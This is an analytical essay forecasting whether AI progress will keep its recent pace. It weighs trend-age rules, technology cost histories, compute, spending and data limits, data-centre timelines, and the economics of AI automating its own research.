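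Users' impressions are hard to convert into a rate of progress. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommends it for difficult, complex or long tasks. That is compatible with a large gain on hard benchmarks, but it fits a one-off jump as well as it fits a faster trend.

We will need later releases to tell those two possibilities apart. If 174 is accurate, the frontier could continue from there at the old pace of 14 points a year or at a new pace of 21. By May 2027 the two paths would be at 181 and 184.5, a gap that ordinary scatter could still hide. By November 2027 they would be at 188 and 195, a gap of 7 points.

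## How long do trends like this usually last?

AI's record is too short to show whether its current pace will last, but many other technologies have improved for years, and some have since stopped improving. Forecasting from a reference class means collecting past cases that seem similar and basing the forecast on how they turned out. If 100 similar trends had lasted at least seven years and 80 of those had lasted at least nine, the forecast for a seven-year-old trend would be a 20% chance of ending within two years. Similar trends are hard to find, so some forecasters start from a rule that needs only the trend's age.

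### Estimating from age alone

According to Lindy's law, a trend of unknown cause will continue for about as long as it has already lasted. Astral Codex Ten applies this to AI and dates the trend from 2019, the usual if somewhat arbitrary start of the "scaling era". The trend is now seven years old, so the rule gives it an even chance of lasting at least seven more years and a 22% chance of ending in less than two.

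The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott arrived at the same formula by a different argument, which he thought of at the Berlin Wall in 1969. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves, 2000) quotes his account. The Wall was eight years old, and Gott assumed that his visit fell at a random point in its existence. That gave a 50% chance that between a quarter and three-quarters of the Wall's life had passed, in which case it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It came down 20 years after his visit.

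To apply the argument to any trend, let *u* be the share of its life that has already passed. If we observe it at a random moment, *u* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A trend that is *A* years old will last *A*/*u* years in total, so it ends within the next *t* years if *u* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *t*). The chance of that is

1 − *A*/(*A* + *t*) = *t*/(*A* + *t*)

For a seven-year-old trend this is *t*/(7 + *t*), which gives 12.5% for one year. The answer moves a good deal if the trend starts in 2012, when neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition, or in 2024, when the ECI sped up:

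| Start of the trend | Age | Ends within 1 year | Ends within 2 years | Ends within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 14 years | 7% | 12.5% | 26% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 12.5% | 22% | 42% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 33% | 50% | 71% |

Some of this disagreement goes away once the forecaster specifies which trend might end. AI has been improving since at least 2012, so the top row applies to whether improvement will stop. The present pace on the ECI dates only from 2024, so the bottom row applies to whether that pace will change. The 50% is the chance of any change in pace, including a speed-up.

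"About as long again" is ambiguous too, because it can describe the median or the average remaining life. In Gott's formula, it is the median, and the average is infinite because a few trends last enormously long. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) instead defines the law as the average remaining life being proportional to the present age. If that average equals the present age *A*, the chance of surviving another *t* years is (*A*/(*A* + *t*))², and a seven-year-old trend has a 40% chance of ending within two years.

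Gott's rule assumes that we observe something at a random moment in its lifetime, which is harder to defend for AI progress than for a tourist's visit to the Berlin Wall. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (Gott, 2007), Gott explains that he would not use his rule at a wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because the guests are there to see it begin. People tend to ask how long AI progress will last when it has just been unusually fast or seems to be faltering, so the moment they ask may not be random.

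A trend's age can still help predict how much longer it will last. *The Lindy Effect* (Ord, 2023) shows that older things can have longer futures even if no individual thing becomes more robust with age. Suppose that half of all trends are fragile, with a 30% chance of ending each year, the other half are sturdy, with a 5% chance, and nobody can tell them apart. A new trend then has a 17.5% chance of ending in its first year. After seven years, most of the fragile trends are gone and about 89% of the survivors are sturdy, so a surviving trend has a less than 8% chance of ending in the following year.

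Gott tested his 95% range, which runs from 1/39 to 39 times the past duration. On the day he published the rule in 1993, 44 plays and musicals were open on and off Broadway. By 2007, 40 of them had closed, all within the range. The range was also right for 295 of the 313 world leaders in power on the day of publication and wrong for 17, with one case undecided. But for a seven-year-old trend, the same range runs from about nine weeks to 273 years, so its success gives little reason to trust the 22% in particular.

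### Fifty-three technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, used the whole history of each technology instead of its age alone. They collected yearly costs or prices for 66 technologies, including transistors, solar panels, polystyrene and beer, and kept the 53 that had improved by a statistically significant amount. In their model, the logarithm of cost follows a random walk with drift:

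*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ

Here *y*ₜ is the logarithm of cost in year *t*, and the drift *μ* is its average yearly change, which is negative when costs fall. The last term is a random shock whose typical size is *K*. Shocks add up because each year starts from where the previous one ended. If costs instead scattered around a fixed line, a bad year would not affect later ones.

To make a forecast, Farmer and Lafond averaged the changes over the last *m* years and extended that average into the future. They tested this by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date using only the data available then. Most of their tests used just six years of data, or five yearly changes, to forecast up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to check. For a forecast *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error, in units of *K*², is

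(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The *τ* in the brackets accounts for the shocks that will add up between now and the forecast date. The *τ*²/*m* accounts for error in estimating the drift from a limited record, which is repeated every year. The fraction in front allows for having to estimate *K* as well. The formula requires more than three yearly changes, so it can't yet be used for a trend that began in 2024.

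Transistors had a drift of −0.50, a fall in cost of 39% a year, and a *K* of 0.24. With those values, the formula gives these typical errors:

| Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | Typical error with 7 yearly changes | Typical error with 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6-fold | factor of 1.4 | factor of 1.3 |
| 2 | 2.7-fold | factor of 1.6 | factor of 1.5 |
| 5 | 12-fold | factor of 2.4 | factor of 1.9 |

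A forecaster who has seen seven yearly changes would expect the cost to fall 12-fold in five years, but would not be very surprised if it fell 5-fold or 29-fold.

In the hindcasts, errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, and they shrank as the record got longer. The squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Farmer and Lafond got a close match once they allowed for this. Trends did sometimes break, but not often or badly enough to make forecasting useless. At horizons of more than 11 years, there was some sign that progress was slower than forecast.

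Technologies that improved faster also improved less steadily. The cost of DNA sequencing fell fastest, by 57% a year, and had the largest shocks. METR's time horizon has grown 3.6-fold a year since 2019, faster than any of the 53 technologies improved. The time horizon measures task length rather than cost, but if the pattern still applies, its forecasts should have wider errors than those in the table.

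The random walk makes a plateau look much less likely than Gott's rule does. With the transistor figures and seven yearly changes, it gives about a 5% chance that the cost will be no lower after one year, and a smaller chance after two or five. Gott's rule gives a seven-year-old trend a 42% chance of ending within five years. The results differ because the random walk's drift never changes, so progress can stall only through unfavorable random changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict a plateau. Farmer and Lafond's method shows how far a forecast is likely to miss if AI behaves like a typical improving technology, but it cannot give the chance that AI will stop doing so.

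### How trend forecasts did in later tests

*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) later extended the approach to experience curves, which relate cost to the total amount produced so far instead of to time.

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) checked forecasts for six energy technologies, made from several past years, against costs in 2019. Forecasts based on time or on production came closer than the experts' estimates, and their ranges contained the true cost more often. But every method underestimated progress in almost every technology. The researchers suspect that policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector, which would affect all six technologies at once. This matters for AI forecasts too, because agreement between several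 trends is weaker evidence when the same forces drive them all.

### Plateaus that came late, and one that came

Solar power is the best-known case of forecasters expecting a plateau too early. In 2013 dollars, the price of panels fell from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. Astral Codex Ten describes how the International Energy Agency kept predicting in its yearly outlooks that installations would level off, while they kept growing at the same rate. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) reports that most energy models have underestimated how fast renewables would spread and overestimated what they would cost. The United Nations made the same mistake with birth rates, repeatedly forecasting that falling rates would flatten out when in country after country they kept falling.

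One reason may be social. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in cost within ten years, even though the cost of solar had already fallen that fast.

Another reason is that an S-curve fitted to early data will usually predict a plateau that is too low and too soon, even if growth really does follow an S-curve. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, simulated thousands of S-curves with known ceilings and fitted them using only their early parts. When the fit covered the first 5% of the curve, the median estimate put the ceiling at about 40% of its true height and the midpoint about seven years away instead of ten. The bias lasted until 30% to 40% of the curve was visible. The failed AI forecast by Ge and colleagues erred in the same direction.

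Extending a trend can also give a wrong forecast. Farmer and Lafond noted in 2015 that simple extrapolation put solar at 20% of the world's energy by 2027, while an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency put it at 16% of electricity in 2050. The extrapolation was much too fast. By Wagenvoort's figures, the world had 1,852 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024. Running at full power day and night, they would have supplied about a fifth of the useful energy the world consumes, and real panels produce far less than that. Experts can also be too optimistic. For several decades, forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three.

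Moore's law is the standard example of a trend that lasted. Farmer and Lafond's data cover 38 years for transistors and 37 for DRAM, a type of computer memory. In both cases, costs fell by more than a third a year on average. Under Gott's rule, a seven-year-old trend has an 18% chance of reaching 38 years.

The air speed record leveled off in 1976, 73 years after the first powered flight, and nobody has beaten that year's record since. Gott's rule, applied that year, would have given a 1 in 74 chance of the trend ending within a year. The example shows that a trend's long history doesn't protect it from a known physical or economic limit. It doesn't refute the rule, because we chose 1976 knowing what came next, and every trend that ends looks safe by this measure just before it does.

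### Which past trends should count?

Moore's law is famous because it lasted, so a list of famous trends will make trends look more durable than they are. A reader of Cook's *Beethoven, The Beatles, and Beyoncé* makes this objection about programming languages, since those still in use come to mind more easily than others from the same period. Gott's tests largely avoid the problem because he included every play that was open and every leader in power on a single day.

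Farmer and Lafond's results are more exposed to selection bias. The results hardly changed when they removed a random half of the technologies, but they had already dropped 13 of the original 66 for lack of significant improvement. One of the 13 was nuclear electricity, whose cost had risen by about 14% a year. They chose which technologies to drop using each one's full record, which a forecaster halfway through would not have had. AI, though, has already improved for years and would pass the same test today. But a technology that improves for a while and then stops can still fail the test, and be dropped, because of its years without improvement.

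Selection can also make trends look less durable. Wagenvoort assembled 120 histories of technologies spreading through society and kept only those that covered a complete S-curve, so every trend left in the collection had levelled off.

The choice of measure matters even within one industry. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) tracked the best available value of individual specifications, such as the clock speed of memory chips, across about 1.74 million electronic components. They counted a rise of more than about 26% between yearly observations as a substantial advance. In a hand-picked set of 29 specifications, 49 of the 63 bursts of such advances lasted only one year. In a wider set of 204, only about one in nine yearly observations showed any advance.

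Comparing AI with these components would lead a forecaster to expect short jumps separated by long stalls, while comparing it with the cost of transistors, from the same industry, would suggest decades of fairly steady progress. The ECI and the time horizon are more like the cost series because both combine many tasks, so a stall on one task can coincide with a jump on another. A single benchmark or skill is more like one specification of a component. The data can't settle which comparison is right, but forecasters can at least name the one they used and report how much their answer changes with a different one.

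### When the causes are known

Caves rejects the idea that one rule applies regardless of what else the forecaster knows. For a woman celebrating her 50th birthday, Gott's formula gives an even chance of living past 100 and a one-in-three chance of living past 150. In another example, a prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after 30 minutes, and 20 have passed. The formula gives a two-thirds chance that at least ten minutes remain, although the prisoner knows that exactly ten do.

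His mathematical objection is that a trend's age alone is not enough to forecast how long it will last. Learning that a trend is seven years old rules out every lifespan shorter than seven years but doesn't change the relative odds of the longer ones. Those odds have to come from somewhere else, such as a reference class or an understanding of the causes, and using Gott's formula amounts to choosing one particular set of them.

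Gott replies that his range is a fallback for when nothing better is available, and he illustrates this with Bill Clinton, who had been president for 127 days when the rule came out:

| Information used | 95% range for Clinton's remaining time in office |
|---|---|
| Time already served | 3 to 4,953 days |
| Terms of earlier presidents | 72 to 4,295 days |
| Constitutional rules and past rates of death, resignation and re-election | 226 to 2,796 days |

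Clinton left office 2,795 days later, so all three ranges were right, though the last only barely. Each range was narrower than the one before because it used more knowledge. In *The Lindy effect*, Ord similarly calls the estimate a good starting point that may become less accurate than other methods as more information comes in.

But more information does not always improve a forecast. M'Hamdi and Jeong first predicted advances from four variables describing each specification's own history. When they added 20 more about competing products and manufacturers, the predictions got worse in 15 of the 19 test years. The experts in the energy study also did worse than trend lines, despite knowing far more about solar panels and batteries than a trend line includes. Knowledge helps most when it identifies a firm limit, such as the two-term limit on a presidency or the top speed of an engine, and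 less when it consists of many weak clues.

Astral Codex Ten accepts that understanding the process is better than relying on Lindy's law, but argues that a sceptic who predicts an early end to AI progress must either offer a model of the causes or explain why Lindy's law does not apply. The process behind AI progress is only partly understood. Analysts know what data centres cost and how many of them companies plan to build, but nobody knows how long researchers will keep finding ways around shortages of training data.

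## Can computing power, money and data keep growing at the same rate?

A forecaster can list the inputs that drive AI progress, estimate how fast each one grows, and work out when it will reach a limit, rather than ask how long trends usually last. The most important input is computing power, or compute, the amount of calculation that chips carry out.

| Input | What it means | Recent growth | Main limits |
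|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Calculation spent on producing a new model | 5 times a year | Chips, electricity, building times, money |
| Experimental compute | Calculation spent on trying out research ideas | No separate figure | The same, plus competition from training and customers |
| Inference compute | Calculation spent on running finished models | 4.6 times in a year, for AI agents | The same as for training |
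| Algorithmic efficiency | How much less compute a new method needs for the same result | Perhaps 3.5 times a year | New ideas, and compute to test them |
| Data | Text to learn from and tasks to practise on | No reliable figure | The stock of human writing, and the work of setting and checking tasks |

The training compute figure covers the leading language models since 2020 and comes from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026. The inference figure is from Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. Raw computing capacity grew only 2.6 times over the same year, so each unit of compute did about 1.8 times as much work for agents. The efficiency figure is much less certain. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, inferred it from METR's time horizons, with a 95% interval of about 2 to 37 times a year.

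All three uses of compute depend on the supply of chips. Each quarter, chipmakers sell about 2.5 times as much computing power as in the same quarter a year earlier. Chips deliver 49% more performance per dollar each year, so spending on them must be rising by about 68% a year (1.49 × 1.68 ≈ 2.5). In 2023 the supply was growing about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since then, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between generations of chips.

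According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while its computing capacity has doubled every seven. The largest sites therefore get about 43% more computing out of each watt every year, which makes power less of a limit than it would otherwise be.

### What building sites reveal

A gigawatt data centre uses about as much electricity as a million American homes and takes roughly two years to build. Analysts can follow the work in satellite images and building permits, so they can already see most of the very large sites that could open in 2027. Epoch AI measures each site by the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power, and expects the record to develop like this:

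| Date | Site | Capacity in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.5 million |
| October 2027 | Goodnight (Google) | 2.0 million |
| November 2027 | Cedar Rapids (QTS) | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

The record will barely move for most of 2027 and then more than double within a few months. Forecasters could mistake the slow period for the end of the building boom. This slowdown may not hold back AI models much, because companies can connect several sites for one training run, although they rarely do so today.

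Data centres could open later than planned. Epoch AI thinks delays are more likely than early openings, and in October 2026 Microsoft cut its spending plan for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering data centres. But a delay of a few months changes a two-year forecast only slightly.

The same evidence is of little use for forecasting 2029 and later. A site that will open in late 2029 may still be a field, so satellite images can't rule it out. Forecasts that far ahead depend on whether companies will want to build and whether someone will pay for it.

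### Gains that can happen only once

An input can grow quickly for a while because companies move resources into it from other uses. The clearest example is reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program rewards it for good answers. It was a small part of training before the first reasoning models in 2024, and then became a much larger part.

Suppose a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning and raises the share to 50% over two years, while its total training compute grows fivefold a year:

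| | Start | Two years later | Yearly growth during the shift | Yearly growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training | 100 | 2,500 | 5 times | 5 times |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 | 1,250 | 35 times | 5 times |
| Other training | 99 | 1,250 | 3.6 times | 5 times |

The rising share multiplies the compute for reinforcement learning by 50, on top of the 25-fold growth in total compute. Growing fivefold a year, total compute would take almost two and a half years to increase 50-fold. The company can't repeat the gain, because going from 50% to 100% would only double the amount and leave nothing for the rest of training. Once the share stops rising, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as total training compute.

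If this boost caused much of the faster progress since 2024, progress should slow when it runs out. The 2026 results show no sign of a slowdown yet. Claude Fable 5.2 set its ECI record in November well above the trend line, and METR's time horizon was still doubling about every 3.6 months. But AI companies rarely publish the share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning, so outsiders can't tell whether that share is close to its ceiling. A recent slowdown might also take a year to show up in the ECI.

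Training runs have also become longer, with Epoch AI finding that the time leading models spend in training has grown about 1.4 times a year since 2020. If a run would take more than about nine months, a company does better to wait for newer chips and methods, and on current trends runs will reach that length around 2027. Without longer runs, training compute would grow about 3.6 times a year instead of five. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of scaling, reaches nearly the same rate by comparing the roughly 24,000 chips that trained GPT-4 in 2022 with the 400,000 to 500,000 newer ones planned for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, in 2026. The newer chips' combined computing power is about 160 times greater, which amounts to growth of 3.55 times a year.

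Leading AI companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. To show how quickly that share could grow, it gives a hypothetical example in which two companies start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples. Their share would double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

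After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's supply. For it to keep growing fourfold a year, chipmakers would have to quadruple their output of computing power each year. With performance per dollar improving 49% a year, spending would have to increase by a factor of 2.7 each year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, six or seven per cent of world economic output. Epoch AI concludes that this would be possible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth. On its dashboard, however, it says that present trends in scale appear set to continue through 2030.

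The companies were still able to increase their spending in late 2026. In November Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, both faster than the industry's. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

The supply of text is also limited. By a common rule of thumb, a developer who uses 100 times as much compute on pretraining should make the model about 10 times larger and train it on about 10 times as much text. If compute grows five times a year, developers therefore need about 2.2 times as much text each year, and the supply of new writing grows far more slowly than that. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that training this decade is using up the available natural text.

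Reinforcement learning partly avoids this problem because a model can generate its own attempts and learn from the results, but it still needs tasks and a reliable way to score them. A short programming exercise is easy to write and check. A project that would take an expert a month is much harder, so the supply of tasks could become a limit just as models become able to do long jobs. The limit would be looser if AI systems could write and check good tasks themselves.

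### From slower compute to later capabilities

In September 2025, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because large projects take longer to complete. A company can rent a few hundred chips almost at once, but needs about half a year to buy tens of thousands. The next steps take longer:

| Investment | What the company has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
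| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Build a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrade a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Build an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time a project takes. They assume that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase at once, because the returns are too uncertain, but will pay for a smaller increase and see whether the resulting models make money before deciding on the next. Longer projects therefore delay each investment decision as well as construction. At the time of the estimate, OpenAI's compute was worth about $15 billion and was growing 2.2 times a year. At that rate it would be worth $1 trillion around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect the growing delays to push this back to around 2035.

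The slowdown Edelman and Ho expected has not yet arrived. They took their growth rate of 2.2 from OpenAI's spending between mid-2024 and mid-2025, but by November 2026 that spending was growing about threefold a year. They also cited an expected completion date of late 2029 or 2030 for Meta's Hyperion, while Epoch AI's data now show it setting a record in January 2028. If Meta keeps to that date, it will show that determined companies can shorten delays more than Edelman and Ho expected. They acknowledged this possibility because xAI had built its first Colossus site in 122 days. They also expected training runs to keep growing for another year or two because companies could move compute from other uses into training, which is another one-time gain.

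Whitfill and colleagues go a step further and turn slower compute growth into later capabilities. They assume that the time horizon depends on the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency improves as researchers run more experiments. If training and experiments keep the same shares of total research compute, this leads to

growth of the time horizon = *c* × growth of research compute

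where both growth rates are logarithmic. Their estimates imply a *c* of about 0.89. When compute grows fourfold in a year, the time horizon therefore grows by 4^0.89, or about 3.4 times, which is a doubling every seven months. That matches METR's trend for 2019 to 2025. If compute grew only twofold a year, the doubling time would be 14 months.

They applied this rule to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. AI would then reach a one-month time horizon at a 50% success rate in 2033 instead of 2029, and at an 80% success rate seven years later than it would without the slowdown. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown begins.

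The evidence for the rule is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the training method stays the same and only compute varies. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as they predicted, but it flattened a little for the largest models. If that flattening is real, the delays would be much longer, and a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two.

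The model's biggest assumption is that compute, rather than the number or quality of researchers, limits research. Allowing for human researchers changes the result little, since halving compute growth then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The model doesn't allow for AI systems doing research that could speed up progress without more chips, which the next section covers.

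The time horizon has since grown faster than the rule implies. It recently grew tenfold in a year, which under the rule would require compute to grow more than thirteenfold, but compute has grown far more slowly. Something else has therefore contributed, plausibly the shift of compute into reinforcement learning. If so, the extra growth will fade when the shift is complete, and the old relationship between compute and the horizon may return.

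This can be turned into a rough set of forecasts. The table starts from today's growth in training compute and removes one source of growth after another. It treats training compute as a stand-in for all research compute, and gives the doubling time of the horizon both if the recent ratio of horizon growth to compute growth lasts and if the ratio of 2019 to 2025 returns:

| Sources of growth that have ended | Compute growth a year | Doubling time, recent ratio | Doubling time, old ratio |
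|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times | 3.6 months | 5.8 months |
| Longer training runs | 3.6 times | 4.6 months | 7.4 months |
| Also a rising share of the world's chips | 2.5 times | 6.3 months | 10 months |
| Also rising spending | 1.5 times | 15 months | 24 months |

Progress slows in every row except the first under the recent ratio, but it doesn't plateau in any of them. Even if spending on chips stopped rising, the horizon would double every one to two years, as long as chips kept improving and the rule held.

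### Money

Money can change faster than the other inputs, since investors can sell shares in a day while a power plant takes years to build. In autumn 2026, AI companies' spending and their share prices moved in opposite directions.

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft invested more than $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). They planned to invest $720–740 billion in 2026 as a whole and more in 2027. Customers also wanted more than the companies could supply, according to Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, quoted in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

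Yet these companies can no longer pay for such growth out of their own income. Epoch AI calculated in June that capital spending at the four companies and Oracle was growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing 23%. On those trends, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more cash than they took in that quarter, and Google's parent company fell $9.1 billion short (Gerut, 2026, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*). The companies remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over many years, but continued growth increasingly depends on outside investors. By June, the five companies had raised $255 billion from them in 2026, more than twice as much as in all of 2025 (Axios, 2026, *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers*).

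Those investors then became nervous. Stanciuc's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026) reported that AI shares fell sharply on 5 November, after American voters backed limits on data centres in the midterm elections. Higher interest rates and doubts about profits added to the fall. The cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reached a record, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). The Irish Times' *US stocks sell-off deepens as AI trade cracks* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than 4% on 25 November.

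Stocks fell again on 4 December, after Nvidia was late with its quarterly filing and news emerged that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets (The Straits Times, *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries*, 2026). The Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported in *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售* (2026) that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target. OpenAI's president had testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. If that spending tripled again, it would reach $150 billion in 2027, and with flat revenue OpenAI would depend heavily on new investors.

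The share prices are better evidence about how easily AI companies will be able to raise money than about what the next models will be able to do. Investors were choosing between companies rather than giving up on AI, since Anthropic's shares rose to a record on the day Nvidia's fell by almost 8%. OpenAI's revenue stalled even though GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied for the highest ECI score, so revenue isn't direct evidence about the next models either.

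For 2027 that matters less, because companies have already arranged much of the money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces almost $50 billion of loans for Anthropic's expansion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion of this to chip systems and will pay it out in about 16 stages as the equipment arrives, including around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. The chip designer Broadcom will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of these loans if Anthropic stops paying. Epoch AI concluded in August, before the market fell, that financing was unlikely to be the main limit in the near term. New loans may now be harder to get.

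The outlook for 2028 is less certain. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated in November that pauses in construction could put at risk about 30% of the American data-centre capacity expected in 2028. Companies can also finish a building and leave it partly empty. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it can order much later than the building. But Google has already promised to buy $924 billion of capacity, equipment and energy over several years, so it can't simply stop spending.

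A fall in spending would slow the growth of compute without reversing it, because the old chips keep running. Suppose new capacity has been growing 2.5 times a year for a long time and nobody retires any chips. The world's total would then develop as follows:

| Spending on new chips | Total compute after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising 68% a year | 2.5 times today's | 6.3 times |
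| Stays level | 1.9 times | 3.2 times |
| Falls by a third, then stays level | 1.6 times | 2.5 times |

A crash in 2027 would therefore leave AI companies with more compute in 2028 than they have now, but perhaps less than half of what the trend implies. The effect on large new sites would come even later, because a gigawatt data centre cancelled today would not have opened until about January 2029.

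Announced plans may already imply a milder slowdown. Fitzgerald thinks the four largest spenders will probably invest a trillion dollars in 2027. That is about 37% more than in 2026, roughly half the recent growth rate of 70%. If spending on chips also grew by 37%, new computing capacity would roughly double each year instead of growing 2.5-fold. To keep growing at 70%, the companies would have to invest about $1.24 trillion in 2027. They gave their first figures for 2026 in January of that year, so forecasters may soon be able to compare their 2027 plans with that number.

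## How would anyone know that AI is improving AI by itself?

If spending on chips slows, AI companies can keep improving AI at the same pace only by getting more out of the computing power they have. Human researchers have always done this by inventing better training methods, and AI systems now do part of that work. Whether AI is "improving itself" depends on which of three claims the phrase means.

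The weakest claim is that AI makes research faster by a fixed factor. If the factor is two, four years of progress take two years, and the trend on an index like the ECI becomes a steeper straight line. A stronger claim is that the factor keeps growing because each better model speeds up the research that produces the next one, so the trend would keep bending upwards. The strongest claim is that this process would continue without people.

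*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as progress that gets faster while the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stay fixed, so people may still be indispensable to it. In the economists' models, even a fully automated process can lose speed if new ideas become harder to find, whereas the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion. The economists avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because, as a short companion note by Whitfill and Cunningham (2026) explains, some people use it for any feedback from AI to AI research and others only for feedback that needs no humans.

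### The condition for a growing speed-up

The usual test is to suppose that AI has taken over all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Better software lets the same chips run more or faster AI researchers, which then improve the software again. But researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more effort.

Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. To double the software once more, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*). Meanwhile the AI workforce has doubled, because it grows in step with the software. If the AI researchers don't duplicate each other's work, each doubling takes

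2^(1/*r*)/2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. When *r* is above 1, the doublings get shorter and growth speeds up. When it is below 1, they get longer and growth fades. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones go like this:

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 29 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
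| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months | 8.5 months |
| 1.9 | 12 months | 8.6 months | 6.2 months | 4.5 months |

The last two rows use the ends of a published range. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9, which Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill derived from the history of three subfields of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues calculate that, at those values and with no other obstacle, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They call the uncertainty substantial because the data are limited and the models are highly simplified.

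Much of the dispute is about compute for experiments. In the past, AI companies added researchers and experimental compute together, so it's hard to tell what either would have achieved alone. If doubling both produces 1.5 doublings of software, and researchers account for 55% of that gain, a share suggested by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, then doubling the researchers alone produces only about 0.8 doublings, and progress fades.

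Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how far researchers' effort can replace compute in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave conflicting answers. Based on limited data, Chan and colleagues think software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments must grow this way. Small experiments can mislead researchers about large models, but researchers already extrapolate from some very small ones.

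Time is another limit. A large training run can take three months or more, and extra AI researchers don't shorten it unless they find a more efficient method. Companies can partly avoid this delay by improving a finished model repeatedly instead of training a new one.

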